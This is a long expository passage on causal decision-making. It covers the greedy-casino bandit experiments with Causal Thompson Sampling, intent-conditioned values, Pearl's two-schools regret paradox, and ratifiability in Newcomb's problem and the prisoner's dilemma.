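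| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.40** |
| M2 | 0.60 | **0.10** | **0.20** | 0.60 |

From these payouts follow the quantities that a gambler might use to choose:

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate, E[Y given A] | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Do-value | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Intent-conditioned value, leaning toward M1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
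| Intent-conditioned value, leaning toward M2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A gambler who sees people winning 40% of the time on M1 and decides to play only that machine will win 35% of the time. The 40% rate is for people who lean toward M1, and he leans toward M2 on half his visits. A gambler who trusts the inspector's experiment plays only M2 and wins 37.5% of the time. A gambler who uses the regret decision criterion always plays the machine he isn't leaning toward. He wins 60% of the time when he leans toward M1 and 30% when he leans toward M2, or 45% overall. The paradox in the name is that M2 is the better machine on average, yet anyone who feels like playing it should play M1.

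### Learning the payouts by playing

Real gamblers have no payout table, so the 2015 paper also tests whether a learner can discover the right rule from wins and losses. All three simulated learners use Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. For each machine, the learner counts wins and losses and draws a win rate at random from the range those counts make plausible. It then plays the machine with the highest draw. Draws vary widely for machines with few plays, so the learner keeps trying those machines until it has enough evidence.

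The first learner ignores its inclination and keeps one count per machine. The second keeps separate counts for each inclination, four in all. The third, Causal Thompson Sampling, also keeps four counts, but it starts with the win rates from the casino floor filled in for the cases where inclination and act agree, so it only has to learn what happens when it goes against its inclination. It also shrinks the draw for whichever machine currently looks worse. If the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.45, it multiplies the worse machine's draw by 1 − 0.30 = 0.7.

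Each run lasted 1,000 trials, and the figures are averages over 1,000 runs. Regret is the number of wins lost compared with a player who knows about the drunkenness and the lights and always picks the better machine.

| Learner | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in paradoxical switching |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Keeps separate counts for each inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
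| Separate counts, floor records and weighting | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The 150.47 follows from the payouts. A learner that ignores its inclination wins 30% of the time on either machine when it could win 45%, so it loses 0.15 wins per trial, or 150 in 1,000 trials, and more practice doesn't help. With the second set of payouts, such a learner would lose 75 wins even if it played M2 from the start. The other eight or nine lost wins come from its plays of M1, which must have made up about a third of the trials.

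Most of the improvement in both casinos comes from keeping separate counts. The further drop from 11.03 to 0.94 is harder to interpret, because only the third learner used the floor records. In the published reviews from NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why the second learner did not get the same data, since it should do at least as well with them. Part of the gap therefore comes from the extra data, and some may come from the weighting, but the two experiments do not separate these effects.

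### Causal, evidential or a third kind of rule

A philosopher will want to know which decision theory the switching gambler is following. Causal decision theory tells him to weigh the four combinations by his current credences and to ask what each machine would pay in each of them. Once he has noticed inclination i, his current credences are P(U=u | I=i). If they match the frequencies in the casino, the causal value of act a is

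Σ_u P(U=u | I=i) · E[Y_a | U=u] = E[Y_a | I=i]

The regret decision criterion maximizes this quantity. The equation assumes that the inclination itself does not affect the payout, which is true in the casino because the sensors detect drunkenness, not the gambler's inclination. The criterion is therefore causal decision theory for an agent that has taken its inclination into account.

Evidential decision theory starts from a different quantity, the expected outcome given both the act and the inclination. It reaches the same place in four steps:

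E[Y | A=a, I=i]

= E[Y_a | A=a, I=i]

= Σ_u E[Y_a | U=u] · P(U=u | A=a, I=i)

= Σ_u E[Y_a | U=u] · P(U=u | I=i)

= E[Y_a | I=i]

The first step uses consistency. The next divides the people who do a by the state of the hidden cause U, relying on the fact that once U is known, the inclination and the act give no further information about what a would bring. Replacing P(U=u | A=a, I=i) with P(U=u | I=i) requires that the inclination screen off the act from U, which holds if the final act depends on U only through I. The last step recombines the groups.

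A gambler who leans toward M1 and then tosses a coin meets this condition. Among all gamblers who lean toward M1, half are sober with the lights off and half are drunk with the lights blinking. The same split holds among those the coin sends to M2, so they win 45% of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues give the same argument using causal graphs in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent's policy takes the intended act as its only input, so conditioning on the intended act closes the path through which the hidden cause could connect the final act with the reward.

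So under this condition, causal and evidential reasoning updated on the inclination both coincide with the regret decision criterion. The inclination plays the same role as the urge in the tickle defense. In paradoxical switching, both decision theories give worse advice to a gambler who hasn't noticed which way he leans. Evidential theory then favors M1, by 0.40 to 0.15, and causal theory favors M2, by 0.375 to 0.35. After he notices, both recommend switching. The casino example therefore supports paying attention to one's inclination before applying either theory, but doesn't support one theory over the other.

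The evidential formula's other requirement is that each act have a nonzero probability given each inclination. A learner that still explores meets this requirement too, because it sometimes plays each machine, whichever one it is inclined to play.

### When the final act carries further evidence

The equality fails if the hidden cause influences the act again after the inclination has formed. Suppose that only sober gamblers have second thoughts. Among those who lean toward M1, the sober ones switch and win 50% of the time, while the drunk ones stay and win 20%. The intent-conditioned values are still 45% and 15%, so the evidential values are each five points too high for a typical gambler with this inclination. Switching is still the right advice, because in the greedy casino every payout for switching is higher than every payout for staying.

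In the clinic, the advice did change when physicians overrode their hunches only for older patients. Evidential theory then recommended treatment 1, while causal theory recommended treatment 0. The regret decision criterion also recommends treatment 0, because the overriding doesn't change the intent-conditioned values. The criterion therefore agrees with causal theory where the two theories differ, although its inventors present it as causal inference and take no part in the philosophers' dispute.

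How often this happens depends on when the agent checks its intent. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, define intent as the act that the agent's ordinary causes would produce if nothing intervened. The 2026 introduction adds that an agent may change its mind several times and that only the last option before the act counts. By this definition, the sober gambler's second thoughts are part of his intent if he checks it after having them. His act can then differ from his intent only because of something that happens between that check and pulling the lever.

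Using the floor records requires a separate assumption. Causal Thompson Sampling takes the observed win rate on M1 as the value of playing M1 when inclined toward it. This is correct only if the people on the floor followed their inclinations and those inclinations arise in the same way as the learner's. Suppose the gamblers on the floor had already learned to switch. In paradoxical switching, their records would show wins on 30% of plays of M1 and 60% of plays of M2, but the win rates for following one's inclination are 40% and 15%. A learner that started from these records would have the wrong values for following its inclination and would treat them as already known.

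### The contextual-bandit objection

The reviewer who asked about the data also had a more basic complaint, that the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as the age of a website visitor, and learns which option works best in each context. The reviewer argued that if a gambler can observe his intention before he acts, the intention is one more context.

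In their reply, also published by NIPS, the authors largely agreed. They wrote that contextual-bandit methods can solve the problem by treating intent as the context, which is the essence of their proposal. The agent observes its intention, pauses, and then maximizes reward "conditioned on that intention as evidence". A defender of evidential decision theory could have written that phrase, but conditioning on intent does no harm here, because a learner that picks its final act by a rule based only on its intent and past results satisfies the screening-off condition.

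The paper argues that the distinction between intended and executed acts still matters. Earlier work on bandits had not made it, and without it nobody could say which of the learner's estimates should draw on records of other people's choices. The paper adds that with two options the learner doesn't even need a record of its intentions, since the acts of people left to themselves reveal what those people intended. It also defends the distinction on the grounds that, when a hidden cause is at work, not every variable is legitimate to adjust for, but the agent's inclination is. This last reason matters more for old records than for the learner's own trials, because a learner that chooses its acts by a known rule can safely condition on anything it used, or could have used, before choosing.

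*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* returns to the objection and distinguishes an intended act from an ordinary context. An ordinary context, like the visitor's age, is the same whether an experimenter watches people choose or assigns their choices at random, but random assignment replaces an intended act and leaves no trace of it in the data. Using the intended act as a context therefore requires an experiment that records the intention before overriding it. The reviewer was right about the computation, however. The learning algorithm that Bareinboim and colleagues propose in 2026 runs a separate copy of a standard bandit algorithm for each intended act, as one would for any context with a few possible values. The causal analysis contributes a reason to record this context, which a designer could easily leave out because it looks like a duplicate of the act.

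Another reviewer suggested an even simpler solution for the greedy casino, which is to relabel the arms as "go with the inclination" and "go against it". Any bandit algorithm will soon settle on the second, which pays 0.45, while the first pays 0.15. Relabeling also works in paradoxical switching, where the two new arms pay 0.45 and 0.275. It fails when the right response is to follow one inclination and resist another, because neither new arm does both.

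The same reviewer worried about ordinary bandit problems in which the inclination is irrelevant. Splitting the data by inclination then gains nothing and leaves fewer trials for each estimate. The 2026 introduction bounds this loss: with K options, the regret of its algorithm after T rounds is at most a constant times K√(T log T), so the regret per round shrinks toward zero. Ignoring an inclination that does matter loses the same amount in every round, 0.15 in the greedy casino. The loss can be as high as half a win per round, for instance if two machines are equally tempting and each pays only when the gambler was leaning toward the other. A learner with many rounds ahead therefore risks little by recording the inclination.

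Whether the rule counts as "counterfactual" depends partly on how the word is used. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, divide treatment into an intention and an assignment. A patient's recorded intention is then an ordinary feature of the patient, like age, and an experiment can measure the average effect of a treatment among patients with a given intention. They reserve "counterfactual" for standards that depend on both potential outcomes of the same patient, such as a rule against treating anyone who would have recovered without treatment. The regret decision criterion doesn't require knowing both outcomes, because it uses only averages over people with the same inclination.

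### Measuring what happens when people go against their inclination

Researchers in causal inference long thought that no experiment could measure these averages directly. The reason, according to *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007), is that evidence that a person took a treatment contradicts the act of withholding it, so no experimental setup can combine the two. An experiment therefore could not reveal how many deaths among treated people would have been avoided without the treatment. With two options, investigators could calculate the averages using the subtraction formula, but with more than two they needed assumptions about the causal structure.

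The way around this is to interrupt people between the intention and the act. Forney and colleagues prove that an agent can estimate E[Y_a | I=i] for any number of options by recording its intent, randomizing the final act among agents with the same intent, and averaging the results. The intent carries the same information about the hidden cause as the act would have, and the agent hasn't acted yet, so it can be given a different option without contradiction. The theorem assumes that the agent can report its intent correctly, an assumption researchers have since tested on human subjects.

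Their example is a larger casino with four machines, numbered 0 to 3. Each combination of drunkenness and lights now sends gamblers to a different machine, again in bold:

| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 0 | **0.20** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Machine 1 | 0.60 | **0.20** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.20** | 0.30 |
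| Machine 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.20** |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 20% of the time, and gamblers whom an inspector assigns at random win 40%. Resisting the inclination is no longer enough, since a gambler who picks one of the other three machines at random wins only about 47% of the time. The best rule, which wins 60% of the time, is to play the machine after the one the gambler leans toward, going from 3 back to 0. Gamblers can't work out this rule from observed win rates and do-values. For machine 1, these imply only that the three unknown win rates, for gamblers who lean toward machines 0, 2 and 3, add up to 1.40.

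The inspector's results are still useful to a learner that records its intent. Suppose it finds that machine 1 has win rates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 for gamblers who lean toward machines 1, 2 and 3. The four win rates must average 0.40, as the inspector found, so the rate for gamblers who lean toward machine 0 is 1.60 − 1.00 = 0.60. The learner has identified the best machine for those gamblers without trying it under that intent. Forney and colleagues combine such inferences with the learner's own trials and with comparisons between machines played under the same intent, giving more weight to the less variable estimates. They simulated 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds each. The combined method had a mean regret of 42.23 in this casino, against 65.04 for the 2015 approach, which used only floor records and its own trials. In a four-machine version of paradoxical switching, the figures were 36.91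 and 64.70. The combined method again benefits from additional data, but a learner that kept no record of intent could not have used the inspector's averages together with its own experience.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask which other counterfactual quantities an experimenter can sample directly. They start from the premise that a person, or a spin of a slot machine, can go through each causal mechanism only once. An experimenter can still record an intention and then assign a different act, because choosing and paying out are separate mechanisms and each runs once. But the experimenter cannot directly test whether a spin that lost on M1 would have won on M2, because the same spin would have to go through the payout mechanism twice. They give an algorithm that decides whether a sampling procedure exists, given a causal graph and a set of experimental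 powers.

Some of these procedures involve no intentions at all. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that software which issues speeding tickets from camera footage is biased by the color of the car. They edit the video so that a blue car looks red to the software. The other drivers have already reacted to a blue car, so the experiment changes the color only for the software. Park and Lee have since studied bandit problems in which the learner's options include interventions of this kind. They show how to discard options that cannot be the best. They also require the experimenter's powers to be stated explicitly, since an experimenter may be unable to produce a counterfactual even when it is well defined.

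### Doctors' first choices

The inclination can belong to someone other than the agent that makes the final choice. The 2026 introduction describes a store where software decides whether to restock after seeing what the manager intends to do. In its worked example, going against the manager earns an expected reward of 0.9 per period at every stock level, while following the manager earns 0.1. Software that ran the store without seeing the manager's intentions would be more autonomous, but it could not use the information in the manager's mistakes.

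Medical statisticians have developed the same idea for doctors, whose first choices may reflect something in a patient's voice or appearance that no database contains. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, add the doctor's intended treatment to the measured facts about the patient and let the treatment rule depend on both. They call the best such rule *superoptimal* because it does at least as well as the best rule based on the measured facts alone. The two rules are identical if there is no unmeasured confounding. In some cases the superoptimal rule always prescribes the opposite of what the doctor intended, as in the greedy casino. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that when treatment takes several steps, doctors whose choices an algorithm keeps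 overriding have little reason to form a considered intention or report it accurately. The paper therefore proposes rules that leave the doctor in charge until switching to the algorithm is expected to help, and that need no record of the doctor's intentions after the switch. Its running example is a trial of treatments for chronic back pain with 630 patients, which randomly assigned treatments in two stages, three months apart, and did not record what the physicians would have recommended.

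## The two schools: when the corrected choice becomes a new inclination

The gambler in the greedy casino corrects his choice only once. He notices that he is about to play M1, so he plays M2 and wins more often. But once he has settled on M2, he is about to play M2, and people about to play M2 do better on M1. Pearl (2010) had already raised this difficulty in *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, using a story about two schools. The paper was first a UCLA technical report, and the *Journal of Causal Inference* published it in December 2013.

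### Four hundred students

In Pearl's story, researchers want to know which of two schools, A or B, has the better program. They draw 200 students at random and assign them to the schools by lottery, 100 to each. They let another 200 randomly drawn students choose for themselves, and 100 of these go to each school. After a year, all 400 take the same state exam:

| | Pass rate at A | Pass rate at B |
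|---|---|---|
| Students who chose their school | 0% | 0% |
| Students sent by lottery | 50% | 50% |

Pearl suggests one way this could happen. School A neglects math and school B neglects history, but the exam requires both. Students pick the school that suits their strength, so a student who is good at history goes to A, learns too little math and fails. If the lottery sends her to B, she learns the math she lacks and passes. Other explanations would also fit the figures, but under any of them the students were consistently wrong about which school would prepare them better.

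### How a student would have done at the other school

Take a student who has chosen A. The table shows that she will fail there, but it contains no direct record of how students like her do at B. To work that out, split the students whom the lottery sent to B by the school they would have chosen, I. With Y = 1 for a pass,

E[Y_B] = E[Y_B | I=A] · P(I=A) + E[Y_B | I=B] · P(I=B)

The lottery gives 0.5 for the left side. Half the students leaned toward each school. Those who would have gone to B anyway fail there, as the free choosers did, so the last term is zero. If x is the unknown pass rate, then 0.5 = 0.5x + 0 and x = 1. So every student who leaned toward A would have passed at B and, by the same calculation, every student who leaned toward B would have passed at A.

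This is the subtraction that gave the casino's 45%, but here the two rates are 0 and 1, so there is no variation left within either group. We therefore know each student's two potential outcomes, although nobody attends both schools. Half the students would pass only at A, and the other half only at B. Pearl sets sampling error aside, but with 100 students per school it would not be negligible, since an error of five percentage points in the lottery's pass rate changes x by ten.

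In their reply to the reviewers of the casino paper, Bareinboim and colleagues recall that Pearl first called this formula an "algebraic trick" and later a "triumph of counterfactual analysis", before he built the paradox on it.

The derivation assumes consistency, the rule that a person's potential outcome under the act she does is the outcome she actually has. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* points out that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper put the rule in terms of possible worlds. In their version, if I actually do a, then of all the worlds in which I do a, the one most like the actual world is the actual world itself. In this form, the rule sounds impossible to deny, and Pearl notes that it is a theorem in the standard logics of counterfactuals.

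In the school example, consistency lets us apply the zero pass rate among students who freely chose B to students who leaned toward B and whom the lottery also sent there. This could be wrong in practice if the way students arrive at a school affects whether they pass. Suppose that students sent by lottery are warier and work harder, so that 20% of those who would have chosen B anyway pass there. The equation becomes 0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5 · 0.2, and x falls to 0.8. The theorem would still be true, but "attending B" would cover two different treatments.

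The derivation also works only with two schools. If there were a third, C, the lottery results for B would give only a combined figure for students leaning toward A and toward C. A student leaning toward A would know she would fail there, but not which other school, if any, would help her.

### Switching and switching back

Suppose that every student reads the results before enrolling. A student about to choose A sees that she would fail there and pass at B, so she decides on B. But she is now a student who chooses B, and according to the results such students fail at B and would pass at A. If she switches back to A, the first result applies to her again. She expects to regret whichever school she settles on, which is the paradox in Pearl's title. Pearl writes that she might as well flip a coin, and adds that this is "not a healthy scientific attitude".

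The regret decision criterion, the rule the gambler followed, tells each student to attend the school she is not inclined toward. Such a rule takes an option and returns an option from the same list, which makes it look self-referential. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues answer this worry by placing the two options at different points in the causal model. With U for the student's strengths, the model has three steps:

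I = f(U)

A = the school other than I

Y = g(A, U)

The student's strengths produce a leaning, the rule turns the leaning into an act, and the act and the strengths together produce the exam result. No step turns the act back into a leaning, so the rule applies only once. The regress requires a fourth equation, I = A, because the corrected choice counts as a new leaning. The student would then have to attend the school she does not attend, so the equations have no solution.

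Whether the advice is stable depends on what counts as the inclination. If it is the student's leaning before she saw the results, she goes to the other school and has no reason to reconsider. If it is her latest leaning, neither choice is stable. Philosophers would say that neither option is ratifiable, and they have studied the same pattern in a case called Death in Damascus.

Bareinboim and colleagues seem to have used both definitions. Their 2015 reply defines intent as what the same factors would have led the person to do without deliberation, while the 2026 introduction counts only the last option before the act. But the later definition is meant for people deliberating in their ordinary circumstances, as the free choosers in Pearl's study did. Some of them presumably favored one school in spring and the other by summer. The study recorded only where they ended up, and none of them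 had seen its results, so the leaning that matches the data is the last one a student has before she reads those results. If she preferred B in spring and A in summer, and then opened the report, she should count herself as leaning toward A.

Her change of mind after reading is different, at least in Pearl's story about math and history. She moves from A to B because the results tell her to, and she would have made the same move from A whatever her strengths were. The move therefore carries no further news about them:

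P(U | leaned A before, leans B now) = P(U | leaned A before)

Her earlier leaning toward A screens off her later preference for B. Changing her mind does not make her better at math, so B remains the right school for her. The regress starts when she forgets that she used to lean toward A and treats her new preference for B as if it came from her tastes. If all students switched once, everyone at B would have first leaned toward A, and everyone there would pass.

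### Which students is she like?

Pearl's own answer concerns whom the data describe. A student is *exchangeable* with the students in a study if swapping her with any of them would not change the prediction of her result. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, bases causal inference, which he treats as "assisted decision-making", on this idea. In his account, someone with a decision to make uses judgments of exchangeability to determine when other people's data bear on it.

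Dawid also distinguishes the treatment a person was going to get from the treatment an intervention imposes. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that he ultimately wants to remove the variable for the intended treatment from his causal graphs, and that without it his approach cannot express the effect of treatment on the treated. A student who leans toward A and asks about B needs that variable, because she must compare herself with students who shared her leaning but went to B.

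Pearl argues that students who know the study's results no longer choose as its participants did. The participants compared the programs with their own goals and personalities. A student who also takes the study into account chooses differently, so the failure rate of past B-choosers need not apply to her when she chooses B. Pearl calls this a step toward a resolution. He concludes that a student who was about to choose A should switch to B. But he writes "We do not know" about whether she should switch to B after realizing how futile her choices are, because the realization may set her apart from everyone in the data.

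His second answer looks more cautious than it has to be, because her choices seem futile only if she accepts two conflicting comparisons. She has reason to switch to B if she expects to do as well there as the students who leaned toward A but whom the lottery sent to B, all of whom passed. Switching back makes sense only if she expects to do as badly at B as the students who chose it, all of whom failed. She cannot be exchangeable with both groups. If the first comparison is sound, she should go to B and stay there.

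Pearl's first answer assumes that reading the results does not change how the student studies. One could defend him by saying that thinking about her predicament might change how she studies, and that no one in the study had done such thinking. But reading the results might change how she studies too, so anyone who doubts the comparison with the lottery students for this kind of reason should also doubt his first answer.

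### The student who ignores the results

Pearl sees a gap in his own argument. A student might dismiss the study, saying "I am special, I know how to maneuver around exams." If all students do this, they choose as the students in the study did, so they are again exchangeable with those students and will fail.

Pearl accepts this conclusion but denies that it is a paradox of choice. Observers can predict that the student will fail, but the student doesn't believe the data and so isn't torn between the schools. Anyone who is torn must have accepted the data, and so differs from the students in the study. Pearl concludes that students who feel torn have no need to be, and that the others are "doomed".

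This reply covers the student who ignores the results, in the sense that the regress never starts for him. He leans toward A, goes to A and fails. But Pearl's description of him as doomed whichever school he chooses is misleading, because a student who leans toward A would pass at B if a lottery, a parent or a change of heart sent him there. He fails because he will not choose B, and an adviser who knew which way he leaned could still help.

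His claim to be special is also weaker than it sounds. The 200 students who chose freely must have included some who were confident about exams, and all 200 failed. If one student in ten had a knack that let them pass at the school they preferred, about 20 of the 200 should have passed. The study could easily have missed such a knack only if it were rare. If one student in a hundred had it, there would be a 13% chance that none of the 200 did. Pearl similarly advises the student to consider seriously whether his assessment of the schools is right, since the data show it to be wrong.

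### A trial that records two leanings

The original data cannot show which leaning carries the evidence, because the study recorded one choice per student and none of the students had read the results. A trial of the kind Bareinboim and colleagues propose, which records intentions before randomizing the act, comes close to what is needed. For the schools, the experimenters would have to record the intention twice, once before the students see Pearl's figures and once after, and then send everyone to a school by lottery. The two readings imply different pass rates for those who end up at B:

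| Leaning before the results | Leaning after the results | Pass rate at B if the earlier leaning carries the evidence | Pass rate at B if the latest leaning does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | 100% |
| A | B | 100% | 0% |
| B | A | 0% | 100% |
| B | B | 0% | 0% |

Only the results of students who changed their minds can show whether a student should keep her corrected choice. If those who moved from A to B pass at B, the advice to switch was good and they should stay with B. If they fail at B, their new leaning is better evidence about them than the old one was. This could happen if a student's strengths also affected how she responds to statistics. For example, students who are good at math might find the figures persuasive only when they point toward B. Pass rates in between would mean that both leanings are some evidence, and a student should then compare herself with others who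 had the same two leanings in the same order.

The students who lean toward A both times include those who ignore the results. Both readings imply that these students would pass at B, so they can be used to test the claim that such students can still be helped. The trial would also need a group that never sees the results. If students who have read the results pass more often at both schools than this group does, perhaps because they now study their weak subject at home, then reading the results has changed the outcomes, and the old pass rates no longer apply to anyone who knows them.

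### The coin

A coin flip gives a student a 50% chance of passing, which is better than following her inclination and certainly failing. People also randomize in games, where a *mixed strategy* means choosing among one's options with fixed probabilities. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to an opponent who notices, while one who tosses the coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does.

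Pearl points out that the students' coin helps for a different reason than mixing does in a game. Mixing in a game guarantees a better expected payoff against an adversary. The students have no adversary, and their coin helps because, like the lottery, it breaks the connection between a student's strengths and her school. Since exam scores follow a rule fixed in advance, which doesn't respond to her strategy, she can do better still by always going against her initial inclination. If she leaned toward A and goes to B with probability p, her chance of passing is p, which is highest when p = 1. A coin makes sense for a student who knows the results but can no longer say which way she leaned before she read them.

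Causal and evidential decision theory agree about the student who remembers her earlier leaning toward A. Both give B a value of 1 and A a value of 0, because that leaning screens off her final choice from her strengths. The theories disagree if the evidence about her strengths comes from her latest leaning, up to and including her final choice. Choosing either school is then a sure sign that she will fail there, so both schools have an evidential value of 0. Flipping a coin has an evidential value of 0.5, provided that deciding to flip it is not evidence about her strengths, so evidential theory recommends the coin.

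Causal theory never strictly prefers the coin. If c is her current credence that she is the kind of student who passes only at B, the causal values are c for B, 1 − c for A and 0.5 for the coin, so the coin is never better than both schools. But whenever she leans toward one school, c shifts in favor of the other. She can settle only at c = 0.5, where causal theory is indifferent between A, B and the coin.

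## Newcomb's problem: ratifiable decisions and what the predictor reads

The better school for Pearl's students depended on a hidden cause, their strengths in math and history. In Newcomb's problem, one option is better by the same amount whatever the hidden cause is, but people who choose it usually end up poorer. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

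An agent sees two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. She knows all this and considers the predictor very reliable.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
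|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Huttegger does the standard calculation for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever option people choose. The evidential values are

One box: 0.9 · $1,000,000 + 0.1 · $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 · $1,001,000 + 0.9 · $1,000 = $101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one box. For the causal values, the agent uses her present credence q that the million is there, and uses the same q for both options:

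One box: q · $1,000,000

Two boxes: q · $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every q, so causal decision theory recommends it.

The evidential argument needs far less than 90% reliability, and a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is good enough. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed evidential decision theory, points out in a later text, *Decision*, that one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

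The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since every one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can agree that an agent who expects to face the problem should develop a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes the forecast, but they still recommend taking both boxes once it has been made.

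### The metatickle argument

Eells thought that an evidential reasoner who knew her own mind would also take both boxes. His argument relies on the metatickle, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Armendt sets out its main premises, which amount to the following:

1. A rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and she knows this. Whatever the predictor detected can therefore influence her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the chosen option look best.
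2. She knows these beliefs and desires when she chooses.
3. If she might fail to do what she chose, her slips are symmetric, in the sense explained for the smoking lesion.

Let R be the full description of her beliefs and desires. By the first two premises, R screens off her choice from the forecast:

P(million | chooses one box, R) = P(million | chooses two boxes, R)

The third premise extends this from choices to acts. If the shared probability is 0.3, the evidential value of one-boxing is $300,000 and of two-boxing $301,000. Evidential theory now recommends taking both boxes, without using any causal notion in its formula.

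Eells's original version of the defense assumed that the choice and the forecast, the two effects of the common cause, are independent given that cause. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober replaced that assumption with claims about rational deliberation. Jeffrey had reached the same conclusion in 1981 without mentioning a common cause. He argued that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast.

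As in the smoking lesion, a small gap in self-knowledge brings back the conflict. With a 90% reliable predictor, the million is 80 percentage points more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Even if the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires removes 99% of this difference, the remaining 0.8 points are worth $8,000. After subtracting the $1,000 she gives up by one-boxing, its evidential value is still $7,000 higher.

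### Objections to the premises

Lewis's objection about agents who cannot read their own desires applies to the second premise. Paul Horwich grants that premise and objects to the conclusion Eells draws from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that an agent may know what she believes and wants but not how her beliefs and desires produce her choice. Suppose two agents share all their beliefs and desires, but one follows evidential theory and the other causal theory. A predictor who can tell which rule each follows will predict both correctly. An agent who is unsure which rule she follows can then learn about the forecast from her own choice, even if her self-knowledge is otherwise perfect.

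Ahmed, who uses the tickle defense only for medical cases, recommends taking one box. The first premise is less secure here than in the smoking lesion case, because a predictor can use anything that correlates with the choice, including habits of reasoning that the agent has never noticed. Huttegger also lists Teddy Seidenfeld and James Joyce among the critics of the argument's assumptions. Armendt doubts that rationality obviously requires either of the first two premises, but his own criticism is of the third.

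### Ratifiable decisions

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed changing the evidential rule so that an agent should make only decisions she would still endorse supposing she had made them. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's slogan: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Sobel suggests that the new rule may have appealed to Jeffrey partly because the metatickle argument works only for very sophisticated agents.

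Write D(a) for the final decision to do a. Sobel's formal version of the definition, in the notation used here, is that option a is *ratifiable* if, for every alternative b,

E[Y | A=a, D(a)] ≥ E[Y | A=b, D(a)]

The right-hand side is the expected outcome of doing b after deciding on a. It makes sense only if the agent gives some probability to deciding one thing and doing another. Jeffrey therefore needs cases where the act differs from the decision, and he uses accidents such as a stroke or a secretly administered drug. A change of mind doesn't count, because D(a) is the final decision.

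To apply the test to Newcomb's problem, suppose that the forecast matches the agent's decision 90% of the time and that her rare slips have nothing to do with the forecast. Each row of the table takes one decision as given:

| Supposed decision | Probability of the million | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

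Taking both boxes is better on either supposition, that she has decided on one box or that she has decided on two, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. The ordinary evidential calculation compares the $900,000 in the first row with the $101,000 in the second. Ratifiability allows comparisons only within a row, where the probability of the million is the same for both options.

### Correlated slips

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that slips may be correlated with the hidden state. His example, which Jeffrey reported in the 1983 book, is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Each is nearly certain to do what he decides, but believes that anything that made him slip would probably make the other slip the same way.

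Suppose one of them has decided to confess. If he does confess, the other probably confesses too, and he serves four years. If something stops him, it has probably stopped the other too, and he serves one. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, although it is better for him whatever the other does. By the same reasoning, staying silent is ratifiable.

The objection also applies if the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions. Suppose the forecast matches what the agent finally does 90% of the time, whatever she decided. Both rows of the earlier table then show expected payoffs of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two, so one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing is not. Ratifiability gives the answer Jeffrey wanted only if the decision screens off the act from the forecast.

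Sobel finds van Fraassen's story implausible. Once changes of mind are excluded, only things like strokes and speeding trucks could explain a slip, and it is hard to see why these would happen to both prisoners together. He still thinks the case counts against ratifiability, because it is possible. Jeffrey had already added an "alas!" to the 1983 text to admit that the rule did not solve every problem. He later wrote that ratifiability had "proved to break down in certain cases".

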